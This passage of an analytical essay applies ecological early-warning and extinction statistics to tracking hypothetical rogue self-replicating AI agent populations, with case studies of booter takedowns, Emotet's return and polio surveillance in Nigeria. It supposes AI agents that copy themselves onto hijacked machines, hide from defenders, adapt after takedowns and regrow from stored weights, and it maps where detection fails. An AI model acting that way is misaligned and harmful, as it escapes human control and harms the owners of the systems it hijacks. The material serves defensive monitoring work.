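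A real population would eventually run short of poorly defended machines or stolen keys, and this could give it a stable size. The model in which Boettiger and Hastings studied chance collapses has both a stable size and a threshold. In a slightly simplified form, it is

additions per week = K × N² / (N² + h²)

losses per week = e × N

N is the number of units, K is the maximum number of additions a week, h is the population size at which additions reach half of K, and e is the share of units lost each week. As e rises, the stable size falls and the threshold rises, until they meet and the population can no longer survive at any size. *Tipping Cascades in a Multi-patch System with Noise and Spatial Coupling* links populations that have thresholds to this kind of tipping point, where critical slowing down should occur.

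The table applies the model to a hypothetical rogue population with a K of 40 and an h of 100. The last column assumes that agents join and leave independently, one at a time.

| Units lost per week | Stable size | Threshold | Weeks until half of a small disturbance has faded | Typical chance fluctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 373 | 27 | 8.0 | 21 |
| 16% | 200 | 50 | 7.2 | 18 |
| 18% | 160 | 63 | 8.8 | 19 |
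| 19% | 138 | 72 | 11.7 | 21 |
| 19.9% | 111 | 90 | 34.9 | 33 |

When losses reach 20% a week, the stable size and the threshold meet at 100 units. At 18%, up from 10% at the start, the population has lost more than half its units, but it still recovers from disturbances about as fast as it did at the start, and its fluctuations are slightly smaller. Recovery slows clearly only when losses are very close to 20%. By then a typical fluctuation is larger than the distance to the threshold, so a chance fluctuation would probably end the population before defenders had collected enough data to detect the slowing.

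The signal comes late here because takedowns speed up turnover. A population that replaces more of its members each week returns to its usual size faster, which hides the slowdown in recovery for a while. Defenders could get an earlier signal if they made it harder for agents to spread. If K fell from 40 to 25 while losses stayed at 10% a week, the population would also settle at 200, with the same threshold of 50, but half of a disturbance would take 11.6 weeks to fade, compared with 7.2 weeks under heavier takedowns. The timing depends on these invented numbers, but two populations with the same size and threshold could show quite different signals, so defenders couldn't choose one level of variance or autocorrelation as the mark of an approaching collapse.

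### Collapses that come too fast or too steadily

The theory also assumes that conditions worsen slowly enough for the population to respond at each stage, but a mass takedown is sudden. If defenders revoked one key and removed 350 of 373 units in an hour, the remaining 23 would be below the threshold in the first row of the table, and the population would tend to die out. The previous month's counts would contain no warning, because the population would have been recovering normally until that hour.

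Parry explains in *An Early Warning Indicator for Tipping Points in Strongly Forced Systems* that the usual signals often fail when a slow system comes under strong outside pressure, because the system lags behind the conditions and never settles at the size the theory describes. Parry proposes reconstructing that size and measuring its fluctuations instead.

Strong random disturbances can have a similar effect. *Flickering as an early warning signal* explains that a very noisy system may jump between its possible states long before it reaches the tipping point, so signals based on slowing are likely to fail. A rogue population that regularly lost half its agents in a single operation would probably be this noisy.

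A population can decline steadily without a tipping point. If agents work independently and their population has a net loss of 5% each month, it will fall from 1,000 to below 100 in about 45 months. The rate of decline will stay the same throughout, so the best warning will be the falling count. *Phase transition behaviour in yeast and bacterial populations under stress* mentions studies in which biological populations also declined without signs of critical slowing down.

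Defenders could also measure recovery directly. *Slow Recovery from Local Disturbances* argues that how long a system takes to recover from a small disturbance can indicate how close it is to a sudden shift. Each takedown is a disturbance, so defenders could remove some agents and see how quickly others replaced them. But if defenders had a 5% chance of detecting each agent in a given month, removing 50 of 400 agents would lower the expected monthly sightings only from 20 to 17.5. That drop would be hard to detect because chance typically changes such a count by more than four. Defenders would need larger takedowns, many repetitions or a far better search.

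### How often to count

How often defenders need to count depends on how fast the population recovers. Suppose a disturbance normally shrinks by half in two days, but takes eight days to do so once the population has weakened.

| Interval between counts | Autocorrelation before | Autocorrelation after |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| One week | 0.09 | 0.55 |
| One month | 0.00 | 0.07 |

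Monthly counts would show almost none of the change, because the population would recover from one month's disturbance well before the next count. The figures assume perfect counts taken at a single moment.

The period over which defenders count newly detected agents can also be too short. Brett and colleagues found that autocorrelation became less reliable when the reporting period was shorter than the time a person stayed infectious, especially when few cases were reported. They suspect this is because successive infections in a chain then often fall into non-adjacent reports. In Anthropic's tests, AI models took between 28 and 150 hours to get a model running on new hardware, so weekly totals might suit such agents. Palisade's agents copied themselves in under an hour, so defenders might need daily or even hourly totals for them.

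Fast replication also shortens the warning. In the water fleas, warning signs appeared at most about eight generations, or 110 days, before the collapse. For AIs that took 150 hours to replicate, eight generations would last 50 days, enough for seven weekly counts. At 28 hours per generation, they would last a little over nine days, and defenders would have one weekly count, perhaps two, before the collapse.

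### Agents that adapt as they decline

AI agents may change while defenders are trying to measure them. Suppose takedowns weaken a population until it needs seven months to recover halfway from a disturbance. Then a variant that finds new servers faster spreads, and recovering halfway takes one month again. The earlier rise in autocorrelation correctly indicated weakness, but no collapse follows. If the weak period lasted ten months and the analyst used a 25-month window, every window would contain more strong months than weak ones, and the signal might never be clear enough to notice.

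A change in the mix of agents can also produce the signal, even if the population's size stays the same. Suppose a population of 400 units contains two kinds, and defenders notice 10% of the first kind each month and 2% of the second. If the share of the first kind swings between 30% and 70% over two years, monthly sightings will swing between about 18 and 30, and their autocorrelation will be nearly 0.5.

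Counting only one strain in a mixed population can make the population look healthiest when it is close to collapse, as an experiment with yeast shows. In *Dynamics of a producer-parasite ecosystem on the brink of collapse* (2013), researchers grew a producer strain, which breaks down sucrose, together with a parasite strain that competes with it. They diluted the cultures every day for nine days, and both strains died out above a dilution factor of about 2,000. As the dilution factor approached that level, the parasites declined. The producers then had less competition and became more numerous, and they were most abundant close to the tipping point.

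A rogue population might contain some agents that find new vulnerabilities and others that only use what those agents have found. If defenders could detect only the agents that find vulnerabilities, they might see the number of those agents grow while the others died off.

Recording the agents' traits as well as their number could help defenders predict a collapse. In the *Didinium* experiments, body size changed as prey became scarce, and including body size among the warning signals generally made predictions more accurate. For AI agents, a comparable measure might be the model size or computing power each agent uses. A population that switched to ever smaller models might be running out of money and close to collapse, or it might only be moving from rented servers to home devices.

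## Telling collapse and recovery from hiding and rediscovery

Suppose defenders record 40 sightings of rogue agents in January, four in April and 40 again in September. The population may have collapsed and grown back, the agents may have hidden for a few months, or the defenders may have been busy with something else. If takedowns removed 90% of the agents, defenders should repeat them and follow up faster. If the agents only hid, the takedowns achieved little, and defenders need better detection.

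### Five explanations for the same rebound

Three possible explanations involve a real fall in the population. If defenders noticed 5% of units each month, it fell from 800 to 80 and was back at 800 by September. The survivors might have multiplied, a variant that withstood the takedowns might have spread among them (biologists call this evolutionary rescue), or the first population might have died out and an unrelated one arrived. In the other two explanations, the population stayed at 800, and either the agents hid until defenders learned to find them again or defenders searched less in spring and more in autumn.

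The table shows what each explanation predicts, including for fixed-effort monitoring.

| Explanation | Takedowns per hour of searching | Spending on computing | Variety of agents | Fixed-effort count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline and regrowth | Fall, then rise | Falls, then rises | Familiar kinds return, perhaps fewer of them | Falls, then rises |
| Evolutionary rescue | Fall, then rise | Falls, then rises | A once-rare kind takes over | Falls, then rises |
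| Hiding and rediscovery | Fall, then rise | Stays about level | Little change | Falls, and stays low unless the agents stop hiding |
| Less effort, then more | Stay about level | Stays about level | No change | Stays about level |
| Replacement | Fall, then rise | Falls, then rises | Newcomers share no keys, code or prompts with the old agents | Falls, then rises if the old search recognises the newcomers |

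A change in search effort is the easiest explanation to rule out, if defenders logged their hours. Rediscovery is also fairly easy to recognise if it came from a better tool, because the old search would still find only four agents in September while the new tool found 40.

Defenders can also check how long the agents they find in September have been running. If the population grew from 80 to 800, at most a tenth of the September agents could have been running in April, or about four of the 40 sighted. If server logs showed that 30 of the 40 had been running since before April, there was probably no collapse. This check works only if investigators can recognise an agent that has moved, because an agent restarted on a new server looks like a new one.

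Defenders may be unable to tell some pairs of explanations apart. Hiding looks like a collapse if the agents moved from rented servers to hijacked home devices, because sightings, takedowns and spending would fall together. Regrowth and rescue produce the same counts, and the variety of agents may not show which one happened. If only eight units survived a takedown, their descendants would dominate the new population even if those eight survived by luck. Rescue and replacement both bring in unfamiliar agents. A shared prompt would suggest common ancestry, but a criminal could have copied the prompt, and agents that rewrite their own code might no longer resemble their relatives.

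The explanations can also be true at the same time. In the earlier example of conspicuous and quiet agents, takedowns reduced both the population and the average detection probability.

### How evolution can rescue a population

*When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (Gomulkiewicz and Holt, 1995) compares how long a shrinking population takes to become small enough for chance events to wipe it out with how long natural selection takes to make it grow again. For example, a population of 1,000 that shrinks by 30% a week would reach 20 in about 11 weeks, so a variant that could withstand the takedowns would have to spread before then.

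Larger populations have a better chance of rescue, because they are more likely to contain a suitable variant already. If a fraction f of the N units can withstand the takedowns, and each of those has a chance s of founding a lasting line of descendants, then

chance of rescue = 1 − (1 − f × s)^N

If one unit in 500 is suitable and s is 30%, the chance of rescue is 95% for a population of 5,000, 45% for 1,000 and 6% for 100. This is a reason to make the first takedown as large as possible, provided it also removes resistant units. Removing only the others doesn't lower the chance of rescue.

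Bell and Gonzalez (2009), in *Evolutionary rescue can prevent extinction following environmental change*, tested the theory on hundreds of yeast populations in normally lethal concentrations of salt. Populations could recover within 25 generations, but they needed to start above a clear threshold size. If AI agents took 28 to 150 hours per generation, as in Anthropic's tests, 25 generations would last between one and five months. That is only a rough guide, since nothing suggests that agents would need the same number of generations as yeast.

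Agents could also adapt without selection, because a language model, unlike a yeast cell, could read about a takedown in the news and change its behavior. If all the agents switched to a safer hosting company in the same week, the population would recover with its full variety, and defenders looking for a single dominant variant would miss the adaptation.

Repeating the takedown may be a better test. If a method removed 60% of units in spring and removes 60% of a known sample in autumn, the population has probably regrown without changing. If it now removes 10%, the agents have changed, although defenders can't tell from the test whether they evolved, learned or came from somewhere else.

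### Separating the population from the observation

Ecologists often analyse such counts with a state-space model, which has one equation for the hidden population and another for what observers see. A simple version is

N(t+1) = N(t) × exp(r + e(t))

expected sightings in month t = p(t) × N(t)

N(t) is the number of units, r is the average growth rate, e(t) is a random shock to the population, and p(t) is the detection probability. The number of sightings varies randomly around its expected value. To fit the model, software predicts next month's count from the current estimate of N, then adjusts the estimate when the real count arrives. The adjustment is smaller when the counts are usually noisier.

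The model can separate the two kinds of randomness because a real loss, unlike a counting error, carries over into the next month. If monthly sightings are 40, 40, 20, 40 and 40, the 20 was probably a bad month for detection. If they are 40, 40, 20, 20 and 20, the population may have halved. This distinction can be unreliable in a short or noisy series.

A detection probability that halved and stayed low could also produce the second series. The identification problem is the same as before, because multiplying N(t) by any number and dividing p(t) by the same number leaves the expected sightings unchanged. Two of the explanations for the original rebound therefore fit equally well.

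| | January | April | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units, if the population collapsed | 800 | 80 | 800 |
| Detection probability, if the population collapsed | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Units, if the agents hid | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Detection probability, if the agents hid | 5% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Expected sightings in both cases | 40 | 4 | 40 |

An analyst can make the model produce an answer by assuming that p is constant, but then the assumption has decided the matter.

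Information from outside the series can help distinguish a real change in the population from a change in detection. For example, if searchers found 5% of planted test agents in both January and April, the fall in the count was probably real. Knowing a limit on how fast agents can multiply would also help. If each unit needed at least ten days to add another, the population could grow at most eightfold in 30 days, so a tenfold rise in the count over that time would have to come partly from better detection or new arrivals.

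Defenders can add a second series, such as spending, to the model with its own observation equation. If sightings fell by 90% while traced spending fell by only 10%, a change in detection would be more likely than a collapse. If both fell by 90%, a collapse would be more likely, unless something had hidden both at once. A second series is most useful when the agents can't avoid both kinds of detection in the same way.

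### Attack-for-hire websites after a takedown

Researchers have had this kind of outside information about booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which knock a target offline by flooding it with traffic. In many of these attacks, the booter sends small requests to badly configured servers and forges the victim's address as the sender, so the servers send much larger replies to the victim. Since 2014, Cambridge researchers have run decoys that imitate such servers, with a median of 65 in operation. The decoys record the attacks without passing the traffic on.

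In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the decoys' records with leaked attack logs from Webstresser, a large booter. The decoys had caught 97% of the attacks that used three common methods, but only a third of all the attacks that were probably reflected. The comparison provided a direct check on detection probability, at least for one booter during a few months.

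On 19 December 2018, the FBI announced three arrests and the seizure of 15 booter domains, which took seven services offline. To estimate the effect, Collier and colleagues fitted a model of the form

ln(expected weekly attacks) = constant + long-term trend + time of year + effect of the police action

The estimated effect was −0.393, or attacks about 32% below the expected level, and it lasted ten weeks. The researchers chose which periods to label as interventions partly by looking for dips in the data, so the results look more statistically significant than they are. But the dips matched known events, and the effects varied between countries in plausible ways. After police took down Webstresser in April 2018, attacks fell in most of the countries studied but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, probably as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation. Anyone who counted only Dutch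 victims would have thought the takedown had increased attacks overall.

*DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) examined the December 2018 takedown using traffic from an internet exchange and two internet providers. It also found only a temporary reduction, and one booter quickly returned under a new domain name. Collier and colleagues also used the running totals of attacks that booters publish to attract customers. These showed which sites had closed, which had returned and which had gained from their rivals' closure. Two of the three largest closed, and the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market.

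From March 2019, the decoy counts stayed flat while the booters' own totals kept growing. Collier and colleagues believe attackers were moving to botnets that send traffic directly to the victim, which the decoys can't detect. Although the decoys had not changed, this fixed-effort count missed growth because the population changed its methods.

Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, seizing 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) tracks the results in four datasets.

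| Source | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| A second network of decoys, AmpPot | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Alerts from customers of the company NETSCOUT (UDP attacks, the type booters commonly use) | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own totals | 55 million | 45 million |

The booters' totals were more than a thousand times the decoys', so we can't tell from these sources how many attacks there were. But the counts from all four sources fell at about the same time, and the effect lasted at most about six weeks in each. Since the sources have different blind spots, detection probably did not fail in all of them at once and then recover.

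The police may not have caused all of the fall. Two of the four sources had also shown a significant drop around Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown, and Vu and colleagues call their estimate an upper bound on the takedown's effect. They could make this comparison only because the records went back that far.

According to the booters' own totals, the recovery came mainly from small new services replacing the seized ones. Of the 48 seized booters, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours, but their new sites had 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones. The two largest booters had escaped the takedown and grew no faster than before. In May 2023, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks barely changed. The booters that remained may have been the more committed ones, although such a small second wave might have had little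 effect anyway.

To reach these conclusions, Vu and colleagues needed exact takedown dates, several independent data series, and names that let them tell a returning booter from a new one. Rogue agents would have no reason to advertise under a recognisable name or publish their totals.

### Emotet's ten months of silence

Emotet was a botnet that spread by email and sold access to infected computers to other criminals. On 27 January 2021, Eurojust and Europol's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* announced that investigators had taken control of its infrastructure. Investigators found the addresses of about 1.6 million computers that appeared to have been infected since April 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*. Police used Emotet's update system to send the machines a file that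 cut them off from Emotet's operators. A mass uninstall removed the malware on 25 April, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021).

Duncan (2021) explains in *Emotet Returns* that some Emotet emails left over from the inactive infrastructure still went out in the following weeks. After that he saw nothing new until November.

Emotet's silence after January 2021 would have been weak evidence on its own that Emotet was finished. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Emotet had stopped sending malicious emails for more than five months in 2020, without a takedown, and then resumed at high volume. For the first five months after January 2021, anyone judging by emails alone could not have told whether this was another break. Investigators had much better evidence because they controlled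 the servers and knew why the machines had gone quiet.

On the evening of 14 November 2021, researchers monitoring the TrickBot botnet saw it send infected machines a command to download an unfamiliar file. Their internal systems identified the file as Emotet. Because police had taken Emotet down, the researchers were suspicious and checked the file by hand, cyber.wtf (2021) reports. The program disguised its code in the same style as Emotet samples from 2020 and hid data in its web traffic in a similar way, but it used different encryption. Its time stamp showed that it was built about half an hour before it appeared.

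Whether this was a recovery or a replacement depends on what counts as the population. G DATA (2021) concluded that Emotet's own botnet had apparently been destroyed for good and that the new one was using TrickBot's infrastructure. A new population had replaced the old one if we count infected machines, but if we count the criminal group and its software, the group had survived without a botnet and rebuilt it. A rogue AI population could similarly come back from stored weights.

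The rebuilding also looked different depending on what researchers counted. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) found a steady base of command servers from November, but few infected machines until mid-January. Emotet had paused its emails over Christmas and resumed on 11 January, according to Unit 42. By early March, Black Lotus Labs had counted about 130,000 different infected machines since Emotet's return. Soon afterwards, the number of active machines dropped to 2,855, then rose to 6,435. Black Lotus Labs had blocked traffic to some of the command servers, but even with a clear view of a known botnet, it could not immediately tell whether the drop was due to the blocking or an ordinary lull.

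### How much silence is enough

If N units each have a chance p of being noticed in a week, independently of one another, the chance of seeing none of them for t weeks is

chance of silence = (1 − p)^(N × t)

If a population has 50 units, each with a 1% weekly chance of detection, the probability of no detections is 0.13 over four weeks and 0.002 over twelve. Twelve weeks without a detection would therefore be strong evidence against a population of that size. If each unit's weekly chance of detection is 0.1%, the probability of no detections over twelve weeks is 0.55, so defenders would learn very little from seeing none.

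The table shows how long silence must last before its probability falls below 5%.

| Units still running | Detection chance of 1% a week | Detection chance of 0.1% a week |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6 weeks | 60 weeks |
| 5 | 60 weeks | 599 weeks |
| 1 | 299 weeks | 2,995 weeks |

Defenders could rule out a large population within months, but ruling out a single agent would take more than five years, even at the higher detection rate. They would detect a growing population sooner. If the 50 units increased by 10% a week, and each had a 0.1% chance of being detected per week, the probability of twelve weeks without a detection would fall from 0.55 to 0.34. A small population that stayed the same size would be the hardest to rule out.

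The formula also assumes that defenders have some chance of finding each unit. Suppose they initially think it equally likely that 50 units remain or that none do. If each remaining unit has a 1% chance of being detected each week, the probability that the population is gone rises to 99.8% after twelve weeks without a detection. But if there is a 10% chance that any surviving population is entirely in places defenders can't search, the probability rises only to about 91%, and it would stay at about 91% however many more weeks passed without one.

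Defenders who don't know p can use a test that the statistician Andrew Solow published in 1993 for species that people have stopped seeing. It needs only the dates of past sightings. If sightings occur at a constant average rate, they should be scattered evenly over the whole period of observation. The chance that all n of them fall before the last sighting, at time L in a period of length T, is

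(L / T)^n

For example, if defenders had eight sightings in the first 30 weeks and none since, the probability is 0.10 after 40 weeks and 0.02 after 50. A low value suggests that something has changed, but not necessarily that the population is extinct. If defenders had sighted Emotet once a week for a year before its break in 2020, Solow's formula would have given a probability of less than one in 90 million after 22 weeks without a sighting, even though Emotet was about to return. The test also gives misleadingly strong results if defenders have cut back their search, because the resulting drop in sightings is treated as a change in the population.

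### Polio in places nobody could reach

Public health officials have to decide when an absence of reported cases means that a disease has gone. This is difficult for polio because only about one infection in 200 causes paralysis, the symptom that doctors usually notice. A chain of 600 infections has about a 5% chance of producing no paralysed patient. In 1996, Martin Eichner and Klaus Dietz simulated how long the virus could spread unnoticed, and found that three years without a case gave roughly 95% confidence that local transmission had ended. The World Health Organization (WHO) certifies a region as free of wild poliovirus only after at least three years without detecting it, under good surveillance.

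Gaps in surveillance can make a surviving population look extinct, as happened with polio in Nigeria. The country recorded no wild polio cases for two years after July 2014, and in September 2015 WHO removed it from the list of polio-endemic countries. In August 2016, officials announced new cases in Borno, a north-eastern state where the Boko Haram insurgency had kept health workers out of many areas. Genetic tests showed that the virus's closest known relative was a strain last seen in Borno in 2011, so the virus had been spreading there undetected for about five years.

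The same kind of test can identify a new arrival. WHO certified its African region as free of wild polio in August 2020. When Malawi reported a case in February 2022, testing linked the virus to a strain from Pakistan, so the region kept its certification.

Defenders would find it harder to trace the ancestry of rogue agents than that of poliovirus. Poliovirus accumulates mutations at a fairly steady rate, so scientists can estimate how long ago two strains diverged. But copies of a model's weights can stay identical for years, and two unrelated populations could use the same public model. Investigators might instead trace ancestry through the notes that agents pass to their successors, if they could recover the notes and the notes included dates.

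Nigeria's surveillance was good enough on average to find most outbreaks, but that average hid areas with almost no surveillance. Defenders could avoid missing similar gaps by measuring detection separately for each kind of place where agents might run. If searchers regularly found planted test agents at cloud companies but never on home devices, a year without finding any rogue agents would be good evidence that none remained at the cloud companies, but no evidence about home devices.
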